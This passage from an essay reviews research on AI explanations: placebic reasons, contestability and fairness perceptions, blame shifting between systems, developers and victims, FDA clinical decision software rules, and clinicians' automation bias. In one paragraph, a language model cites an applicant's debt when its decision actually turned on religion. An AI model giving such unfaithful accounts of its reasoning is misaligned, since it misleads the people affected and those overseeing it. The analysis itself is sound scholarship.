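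### Reasons with almost nothing in them

An explanation can sway people even when it tells them nothing. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter ask 120 people at a photocopier whether he or she could go ahead of them. The experimenter gave no reason, a real one (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one.

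With twenty pages, however, only 24% agreed after the empty reason, the same as with no reason, compared with 42% after the real one. Langer and colleagues had expected people to pay more attention to larger requests. Losing a lawsuit matters far more than waiting for someone to copy twenty pages, so the photocopier study is weak evidence that an empty reason would pacify a litigant. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by Folkes, found that people complied less often when the reason was something the experimenter could have controlled.

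Eiband, Buschek and Krémer applied the idea to algorithms in a laboratory study, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food with a real explanation, an empty one or none. They report that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. But with about ten people per group, the study would usually have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

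Henning and Langenbach (2024) provide the best evidence on empty reasons in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. They asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate invented decisions by public authorities about an asylum seeker's transfer, a university place and a daycare place. In the daycare case, some participants saw a letter that only refused a mother a place for her child. For others, the letter added that the authority allocates places under the "applicable regulations", which she could have assumed anyway.

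Other versions stated the general criteria for allocating places. Some of these also gave the cause in her case (the centres she had chosen were full) or a counterfactual (she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away). Half the participants read that the decision was fully automated, and the others saw an official's signature. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised perceived fairness on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason, across all three decisions.

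| Reason given | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| General criteria | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Criteria and cause in this case | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| Criteria and counterfactual | 1.10 | 0.74 |

The empty reason had about a quarter of the effect of the causal one when the decision was automated, and nearly half when an official had signed it. Participants clearly responded to the content of the reasons overall, but for university places decided by a human, they did not rate reasons about the individual case as significantly fairer than the empty one. Reasons about the individual case also raised ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones, which reduced the advantage of human decisions from almost 0.6 points to about 0.2.

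However, participants could not check the letter's content. The same letter would have received the same ratings even if the daycare centres had had free places. The experiment therefore shows that people value reasons about their own case, but not that they can tell true reasons from false ones. It also measured perceived fairness, and someone may think a decision unfair without planning to challenge it.

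Poor explanations sometimes lower people's trust in an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Some received plausible explanations that did not match what the AI computed. Fewer of these people followed the AI, and participants tended to trust their own intuition. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations of an image classifier, and people who saw less meaningful ones underestimated the system's accuracy. Most people have opinions about songs and can see what is in a picture. A litigant similarly knows the facts of the dispute and might notice if an explanation got them wrong, but would find it much harder to notice a mistake about the law or about what the model computed.

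### Explanation, oversight and the chance to contest

The Dublin researchers varied only the explanation, but Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) varied three safeguards separately in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They told 267 people about Kim, whose loan application a bank had refused. Some participants saw how much each item in the application had counted and what would have changed the result, while others saw only which items the bank had asked for. Some read that the system was fully automatic, others that an employee checked the cases in which its confidence was low.

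The third safeguard was a chance to contest the refusal. One third of the versions offered no such chance. In another third, Kim could object and send more information, and the same system would decide again. In the rest, Kim could ask a person who had played no part in the first decision to make a new one using the original information. The loan was for either a house or a holiday, which made no difference to the main results.

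Explanations raised informational fairness, the sense that the bank had given Kim a thorough and understandable account. They accounted for 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The chance to contest the decision raised procedural fairness and accounted for 14% of the corresponding variation in those ratings. The two ways of contesting raised it by about the same amount. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely under no effect as under some effect. Participants rated the process as slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved.

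The chance to contest the decision improved participants' view of the procedure by about the same amount whether or not Kim had received an explanation. Participants did not seem to share the view, often argued by legal scholars, that people need an explanation to contest a decision properly because it gives them something to argue with. When Yurrita and colleagues used the two kinds of fairness to predict how fair the decision seemed overall, a one-point rise in procedural fairness went with a rise of 0.87 points, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. A bank that offers a good explanation but no appeal has therefore probably chosen the less effective way to seem fair.

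Even with an appeal procedure, people felt that Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of Kim's voice in the process averaged −1.84 without a chance to contest, −0.81 when Kim could object and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Ratings of Kim's influence over the result also stayed below zero. A court hearing might do better. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that a hearing and easier-to-interpret decisions each narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges.

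These results do not contradict the Dublin finding about respect, because Yurrita and colleagues class respectful treatment as interpersonal fairness, which they did not measure. They also did not ask whether Kim should appeal, so their study shows that people value the chance to contest a decision, but not whether an explanation makes people less likely to contest it.

How useful an explanation is for an appeal depends on what it covers. In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to contest. Twenty-eight named the factors in the decision or their weights, and ten objected to the use of AI at all. A list of weights helps the first group, but the second would need to know why the organisation chose to use the system. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) calls for explanations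 to include this reason. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly argue that justifications help people judge whether a system is acceptable and choose a suitable way to contest it.

### An experiment that would separate the two readings

To find out whether explanations discourage appeals against mistaken rulings, researchers would have to vary both the explanation and whether the ruling is correct. They could give each participant a short case file and a ruling against them. Half the rulings would contain a mistake, such as a misread date or an ignored receipt, and a panel of judges would confirm beforehand which rulings were wrong. Participants could then pay £1 to appeal and would receive £3 if the ruling was wrong, so an appeal would be worthwhile whenever they thought the chance of a mistake was above one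 in three.

The key measure is the gap between the appeal rates against wrong and sound rulings. In the table of 1,000 rulings, the gap is zero without explanations (60% and 60%) and zero if explanations discourage everyone equally (45% and 45%). It grows to 40 points if explanations help people spot wrong rulings (81% and 41%). If explanations discouraged appeals mostly against wrong rulings, the gap would be negative. Researchers would need about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point change in the gap.

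More groups could show why the appeal rate changes. One could receive a courteous letter that explains nothing, to test whether respect alone lowers the rate. Another could receive a plausible explanation that leaves out the mistake, to measure the harm from the misplaced trust that Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* warns about.

Earlier experiments make the discouraging reading plausible. When people judged short biographies with an AI's help, for example, explanations changed how often they overrode it but did not help them tell which recommendations to override. Litigants may do better because they have more at stake and know their own cases well.

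### Who gains from fewer appeals

Courts control the explanation of a ruling and also benefit from fewer appeals, because appeals take up time and can end in a public reversal. Judges have a duty to be impartial and do not profit from refusing a claim, so their conflict of interest is weaker than a lender's, but court administrators and software suppliers have targets of their own. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Nuffield Foundation's review of administrative, civil and family justice, *Artificial intelligence and justice* (2026), found that the UK justice system measures AI's performance only by operational efficiency, and not by whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. By that measure, a fall in appeals would look like an improvement even if the rulings people stopped challenging were wrong.

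A court service could also test ten versions of an explanation and keep the one that led to the fewest appeals. Every version might be true, and nobody would need to intend harm. An organisation that runs such tests would know which explanation will prevent complaints, whereas the lender who picks a convenient baseline has to guess.

Courts also discover their system's mistakes through appeals. In the example, 10% of the 1,000 rulings are wrong. Without explanations, the court finds 60 of these mistakes through appeals, an apparent error rate of 6%. If explanations discourage everyone equally, it finds only 45, so the apparent error rate falls to 4.5% although the system is no more accurate. The court could then quote the lower figure in its next explanation as evidence that the AI is reliable.

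An independent reviewer could detect this by rechecking a random sample of the rulings that nobody appealed. The last two rows of the table each have 550 of these. A sample of 200 would contain about 20 wrong rulings if explanations discourage everyone equally, but only about 7 if they help people spot mistakes. The reviewer would need access to the case files, which the court controls.

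## Whether explanations change who is blamed

An explanation can affect whom people blame for a decision as well as whether they appeal against it. Baum and colleagues hoped that explanations would help people blame the right person, since a manager who has seen why the system ranked April last can no longer plead ignorance. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, however, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations could lead people to blame the system and the decision subject more, and to blame the developer less, even though the developer chose what kind of explanation the system would give.

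### How an explanation could misdirect blame

The argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, in which blaming people means responding to the reasons they acted on when those reasons fall short of what others could expect of them. A bare refusal from a lender's system contains no reasons to respond to. Once the system adds "because your income is too low", it appears to have considered the applicant's income and made a decision.

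Lima and colleagues predict that people will blame a system more if it explains its decisions, and they describe two ways this could happen. People treat beliefs and desires as signs of intention, so a system that gives reasons may seem to have refused an applicant on purpose. Explanations also tend to make people trust a system too much, so those who see no intention may still think it competent. They may then blame it because people blame whoever seems able to have prevented a harm.

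The idea of meaningful human control brings the decision subject into the argument. One condition for such control, called tracing, requires that some person understand what the system can do and what effects it has. An explanation written for applicants seems to give them that understanding. If the lender tells the applicant with 63 points that 8,500 euros more income would have been enough, the refusal can look like something the applicant could have avoided. Lima and colleagues consider this control largely illusory. For example, telling applicants that a loan was refused for lack of collateral does not give them any collateral.

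Blaming applicants on the basis of advice about what they could change also confuses the future with the past. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes recourse (guidance on what an applicant could change to get a better decision) as forward-looking, and contestation as backward-looking. Blame is also backward-looking, and an applicant who could earn more next year may have been unable to earn more last year. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that recourse usually begins after the target has been fixed. The applicant can work towards 80 points but has no say in whether 80 is a sensible threshold.

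Developers could take advantage of both effects. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" from Rubel and colleagues to describe using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect action. A developer could present the system as the decision-maker and point to the reasons it gives, or emphasise how much power applicants have over their own scores. A developer could also offer explanations as a show of good conduct to keep regulators away.

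People used computers as scapegoats before explanation tools existed. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) cites Helen Nissenbaum's comparison of blaming a computer with blaming the bullet in a shooting, and warns that mathematical guarantees can also be used to deflect blame. For example, a lender might answer a complaint by proving that its model wrongly refuses only 5% of creditworthy applicants. The proof may be correct, but it doesn't explain the decision to an applicant among that 5%.

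Some steps in this argument are philosophical, such as the claims that machines are not fit objects of blame and that a counterfactual gives an applicant little real control. Others are predictions about how people will react:

- People will blame a system more if it gives reasons.
- They will blame the humans behind it less as a result.
- They will blame decision subjects more after learning what those subjects could change.
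- Developers who encourage these reactions will succeed in escaping blame.

The 2022 paper makes these predictions cautiously, mostly saying that people "could" see things this way. Most of its evidence comes from research on how people blame machines in general, whether or not the machines explain their decisions. A court could hold a developer liable whatever the public thinks, but Lima and colleagues argue that public opinion influences regulation and that a law far removed from ordinary views of responsibility may provoke a backlash.

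### Taylor's rejection

A year later, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested the predictions about systems and the humans behind them in three online studies with 1,153 people. In the first, 209 US residents read about Taylor, a woman who had just graduated and applied for a job as a software developer. The firm, Systemy, used an AI system to decide whom to hire, and the system rejected her. Some participants saw a rejection email that gave no reason. In a second version, the email said the system had rejected her because she lacked the necessary experience, and in a third, because she was a woman.

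Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and Systemy (the deployer) deserved, from 0 (no blame) to 6 (extreme blame). The table shows the averages.

| Who received the blame | No reason | Lack of experience | Being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 3.25 | 2.68 | 3.18 |
| Developer | 3.51 | 3.78 | 5.25 |
| Deployer | 3.91 | 3.90 | 5.07 |

The experience-based reason did not significantly change how much the developer, the deployer or the system was blamed. The discriminatory reason raised blame for the developer by about 1.7 points and for the deployer by about 1.2, but did not change blame for the system.

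Lima and colleagues measure the size of these effects with partial eta squared. Since the type of email was the only factor in this analysis, partial eta squared is the share of all the variation in blame ratings that the type of email explained. It was 0.17 (about 17%) for the developer, 0.08 for the deployer and 0.01 for the system. Lima and colleagues count 0.02 as small and 0.06 as medium.

### Emergency patients

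Participants saw losing a job opportunity as only moderately harmful, so the second study used a more serious scenario, set in a hospital emergency room. 406 people read that Taylor had felt nausea and discomfort in her left arm for three days, and that the hospital's AI system classified her as non-critical. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason, cited her lack of pre-existing conditions, or cited her being a woman. After eight hours she either saw a doctor and received medication, or had a heart attack and died.

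The developer again received the most blame when the reason was discriminatory (4.96, against 4.27 with no reason; partial eta squared = 0.06). The hospital's blame depended more on the outcome, rising from 4.40 when Taylor got her medication to 5.16 when she died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may blame each party for what it controls. A developer determines what reasons a system can give, while a hospital decides whether to use the system on patients.

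The third study, with 538 people, added patients with signs of kidney failure and explanations that cited race. Some real medical decisions about kidney disease do use race, so these explanations were more realistic than an email announcing illegal discrimination. The results were similar. But neither hospital study found that people blamed the hospital significantly more when given a discriminatory reason than when given no reason. The effect on deployers therefore seems less reliable than the effect on developers.

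### Which predictions survive

A neutral reason did not make people blame the system more. The system received less blame with such a reason than without one in the first two studies and slightly more in the third, but none of these differences was significant. Averaging the three results, weighted by their precision, gives a drop of about 0.2 points in the system's blame, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.1. If the predicted rise exists, it is therefore probably very small. The average changes in blame for developers and deployers were close to zero.

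The results for discriminatory reasons are even harder to reconcile with the 2022 argument that people blame a machine for the reasons it appears to act on. When the machine rejected Taylor because she was a woman, participants blamed the developer instead of blaming the machine more, as if the reason were evidence about the people who had built the system. Lima and colleagues suggest that people think machines lack the mental capacities needed for prejudice.

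How much participants blamed the system depended far more on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine than on the experimental conditions. Some wrote comments such as "blame cannot be assigned to software" and blamed it very little. Others pointed out that the AI had made the judgment, and blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. The experimental conditions alone explained 3% of the variation in the system's blame, and adding differences of this kind raised the figure to 44%. Part of this association is to be expected, though, because participants wrote the comments to justify the ratings they had just given.

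The evidence on whether people who blame the machine blame the humans less is mixed. People who held the system responsible in their comments blamed its developer slightly more than others did, by about a third of a point. This is evidence against the scapegoat theory, although some people may blame everyone more. But in the second study, participants who commented on the system without mentioning the humans behind it blamed both the developer and the hospital somewhat less.

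The studies also suggest why a developer might want to choose carefully which reason a system gives. Participants who read that Taylor lost the job because she was a woman learned of a wrong that the other groups did not know about. If a system discriminates but cites lack of experience, its developer can expect about 1.5 points less blame. Language models can substitute reasons like this without anyone planning it. One cited an applicant's debt to explain a loan decision that had changed when the applicant's religion was changed. Developers therefore seem to be blamed more when an explanation reveals something damning, which is also when they have most to gain from a different one.

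Lima and colleagues find it reassuring that the mere presence of an explanation did not shift blame, because a developer would have to deflect blame on purpose. But no developer in their stories tried to do so. For example, nobody at Systemy told the press that the algorithm had made an independent choice, or that applicants could easily improve their chances. The explanations were also only one sentence long. A chatbot that defends a refusal in the first person for ten minutes might seem much more like an agent, and these studies cannot show whether people would blame it more.

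They also never asked how much blame Taylor deserved, so the prediction about decision subjects remains untested. None of the emails told her what to change.

### Blame for the people working with the system

An earlier robot study, *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), did find that explanations can affect blame. It examined how a robot's autonomy and transparency influence whom people hold responsible. According to Lima and colleagues' summary, people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake.

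That blame is not necessarily misdirected. For example, if a delivery robot reports that its wheel jammed, people may not wrongly suspect a nurse of getting in its way. The robot's users were also probably individuals who worked with it, whereas the "user" in the hiring study was a company. People can learn more about an individual's conduct from an explanation of a mechanical fault than they can about a company's decision to automate hiring from a one-line reason.

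People may also take more responsibility on themselves when they work with an AI than when they work with a colleague. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 302 people to imagine processing loan applications at a bank, with either an AI system or a colleague. Customers complained of discrimination, and an internal audit found the team responsible without identifying who had made the mistake. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (none of it mine) to 100 (all of it mine). Those paired with an AI assigned themselves an average of 47.8, compared with 40.8 for those paired with a colleague.

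The difference was larger in three further studies, which brought the total to 1,801 people. In one, observers assigned a human employee about 65 points when the partner was an AI and 51 to 54 when it was another employee. The results differed little between a serious offence and a filing error. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. They suggest that people see an AI as working within limits set by others, so the human is the one who could have decided differently. Ratings of autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured them, although this evidence is correlational.

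The slider only let participants divide responsibility between the human and the teammate, so anyone who thought the bank or the developer was responsible could not say so. A person who thinks software can't be responsible for anything would have to put the slider at 100, even if they felt no more at fault than they would with a human colleague. If 12% of participants did this and everyone else answered as they would have about a human colleague, the average would rise from 40.8 to 47.9, almost exactly the result of the first study. Answers were more spread out in the AI group, as they would be if a minority had chosen 100.

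In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed an AI system more than its user when the user gave it a harmless goal and the system independently chose a harmful way to reach it, causing financial losses. This is compatible with the finding from the bank stories if people assign responsibility to whoever seems to have had a choice. In those stories, nobody knew who had made the mistake, and participants seem to have assumed that the human had more freedom to prevent it.

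Explanations might therefore affect blame in such teams by changing who seems to have had a choice. Reasons that sound like deliberation could raise the AI's share of the responsibility. As Baum and colleagues would expect, a loan officer's share could rise if the explanation lets the officer see the problem in advance. Nyilasy and colleagues list explainability among the features that might alter the effect they found, but they didn't test it. They think human responsibility is beneficial if it fills a responsibility gap, but dangerous if employees take the blame for a fault in the model.

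Higher ratings of responsibility do not necessarily lead to harsher treatment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could pay from their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly. Participants held these people more responsible when they had followed selfish advice from an AI rather than from a human, but punished them equally. The content of the advice did affect punishment, which was milder after selfish advice than after no advice. Similarly, if explanations slightly changed how much people blamed a loan officer, the officer's employer might still treat the officer the same.

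### Blame for the person harmed

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the explanation and also measured how much people blame the person the decision was about. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) studied explanations for rejected job applicants, but its main outcome was perceived fairness. *Why Always Me?* (Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier, 2025) measured self-blame. According to Universität Bielefeld, rejected applicants blamed themselves more when a human had turned them down than when an algorithm had. The study varied who made the decision, so it doesn't show how a counterfactual in the rejection letter would affect self-blame.

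The closest evidence on blaming the victim comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping call or the loss of a company's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person using it and the system. The jurors were then told that the law does not treat an AI system as a person, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

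Of the jurors, 36% had assigned some fault to the system in at least one case. One of them began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the system, and ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. The company would have ended up with 55% if it had taken over the system's share. In a real trial under ordinary comparative negligence, where courts reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the juror's change would have reduced the compensation for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

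Nguyen and colleagues counted how often this happened in the 97 judgments that had blamed the system. In 71 of them, some of the system's fault moved to the victim, the user or both instead of to the company, and the victim's share rose in 40 of those 71. But a juror may not think the company should answer for everything its system does. A juror who scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion would get about 12%, 47% and 41% in the example, which also raises the victim's share a little. By that more lenient standard, fault moved away from the company in 26 of 95 judgments, and to the victim in 13.

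Some of those 13 jurors may have changed their minds only because they read the case a second time, since no group repeated the task with the system still on the list. The victims had also contributed to the harm in ways that a refused borrower usually hasn't. In the kidnapping case, a couple's online videos had enabled criminals to clone a voice, and the husband had sent money without checking. Even so, the results suggest that blaming a machine can eventually leave the victim worse off. Where a court must assign fault to people or companies, it has to reassign the machine's share, and developers and deployers have lawyers to argue that others should bear it.

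Explanations could have their strongest effect on how much observers blame a decision subject when that person is refused a second time. Suppose the lender refuses two applicants with 63 points and tells each by letter that 8,500 euros more income would have been enough. The first stays in the same job without a raise and applies again six months later. The second finds a job that pays that much more but loses the points for tenure. The lender refuses both again. Observers who have read the letter may feel that the applicant who stayed had been warned, even if no better job was available, and that the one who moved was careless about tenure. Researchers could test this by showing all observers both histories but only half of them the letter, then asking everyone how much each applicant was to blame.

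## Doctors who receive explained recommendations

In the bank experiments, people took on more responsibility when their partner was an AI system than when it was a colleague. American law similarly gives doctors more responsibility, because it regulates some medical software less strictly if a doctor can check its reasons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software intended for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The fourth is that the developer intends the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

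### The independent-review test

Under the other three criteria, the software may not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines, and support a professional's judgment without replacing it. Software that advises patients directly still counts as a device, however well it explains its advice.

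The FDA published its current reading of the law as non-binding guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing guidance from 2022, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, list the information it uses, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and point out any missing or unexpected data. The FDA expects this background information even when the software is complex or proprietary.

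Software for urgent decisions fails the test, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead of the third. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore still a device.

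In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for the doctor. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA classifies the program as a device only because it fails the fourth criterion. The doctor cannot tell what information the program considered, whether the training cases resemble the doctor's own patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendations. If the developer supplied these details, the program would no longer be a device, even though its algorithm and its errors would be the same.

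The developer of a device may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. If the software is exempt, the FDA does not have to examine whether its recommendations are good, and the first person outside the company to check one may be the doctor who receives it. The explanation thus moves part of the duty to check from the developer to the doctor. The developer does not have to prove that doctors can check the recommendations well, because the legal test is what the developer intends. The FDA says only that "in some cases" developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations.

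The FDA is aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It distinguishes following bad advice from failing to act because no advice appeared, and notes that urgency makes the bias worse. Excluding urgent decisions from the exemption is a sensible response, but the exemption still assumes that a doctor with enough time and information will notice when the software is wrong.

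### Doctors and heatmaps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. They assessed two patients without help and six with an AI model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

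About half the participants also saw explanations of the predictions. These were heatmaps, which coloured the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The table shows diagnostic accuracy, calculated from the changes the researchers reported.

| AI assistance | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | Not applicable |
| Reasonably accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
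| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps therefore seemed to recover about 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. It is unclear whether they help somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would be well short of the 11.3 points lost.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and little of the lungs, which should have made the bias fairly easy to notice. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour said that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". A heatmap shows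 where the model found something but not what it found, so a doctor who sees a highlighted collar bone still has to work out that the model is estimating age.

Software that analyses X-rays fails the first of the four criteria, so the FDA would have regulated this tool with or without heatmaps. The study is therefore evidence about the exemption's assumption but not about a typical exempt product. The participants were also clinicians who treat patients in hospital wards, not specialists in reading X-rays.

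Specialists do not seem to gain much from such explanations either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced each prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

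Experience offers some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A rule that relies on the doctor's independent review will therefore protect patients less when the doctor is inexperienced.

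Hiding doubtful predictions is an alternative to explaining them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases. When the AI was wrong, showing its prediction lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. Replacing the prediction with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the loss. But the clinicians then failed to give needed treatment more often than they did without AI, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so a real system, which must estimate which of its predictions are wrong, would probably do worse.

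### Doctors and written explanations

Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences and cite the literature, which is closer to what the FDA expects of exempt software. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each, using a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

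Radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But when both the diagnosis and any explanation of it were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the diagnosis alone. These figures do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

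The benefit must then have come mainly from cases where the model was right. The model was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). The step-by-step format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness. It had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, though the format could make the least difference in those cases.

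Wrong advice misled radiologists most often when it came as a ranked list. When the list's first diagnosis and the accompanying explanation were wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80% of the time. The model made different mistakes in each format, so part of the gap may reflect more plausible wrong answers. Still, the result is awkward for the FDA, which accepts a prioritised list of options as support for a doctor's judgment but is warier of software that names a single answer. It does not intend to enforce the device rules on single answers when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A list may steer the doctor towards its first item as firmly as a single answer would, even though it appears to leave the choice to the doctor.

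*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases. Biased output greatly reduced this benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, which found that explanations written by a language model made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

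Citations should be easier to check than reasoning, because the doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

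The physicians' response to the system depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: switched to the system's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. A wrong answer that is nearly right may both come with better-looking sources and be harder to reject. Physicians who were already inclined to change their minds may also have read the sources more generously. Even so, physicians who looked at the sources and found no support almost always kept a correct answer (lower right-hand cell), which is the best result for independent review in any of these studies.

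Following a well-supported answer was also a sensible policy. According to Chanda and colleagues, the system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. A doctor who trusts apparently well-supported answers will do well on average but will sometimes be wrong despite a convincing citation, and those errors are what patients may sue over.

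### What mock jurors decide

When a patient sues, jurors judge whether the doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Across four versions of the story, an AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

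Participants judged doctors more favourably when they accepted advice to give standard care than when they rejected it. But when the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose brought doctors no comparable advantage. Participants seem to have counted both following normal practice and following the AI in a doctor's favour, so they judged doctors who did only one less favourably than doctors who did both.

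In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told 1,334 American adults about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. In some versions, no AI was involved. In others, an AI system had also found nothing, or had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed. Two further versions added the system's error rate, either how often it was wrong when it found nothing or how often its alarms were false. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

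| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| AI also found nothing, error rate given | 34% | 56% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| AI flagged the abnormality, error rate given | 49% | 73% |

A radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI system faced greater legal risk than one who had used no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken system gave little protection, since the differences of 6 points and 1 point from the version without AI were not significant. A doctor worried about lawsuits is therefore safest not disagreeing with the AI, even though such disagreement is supposed to protect patients from the AI's errors.

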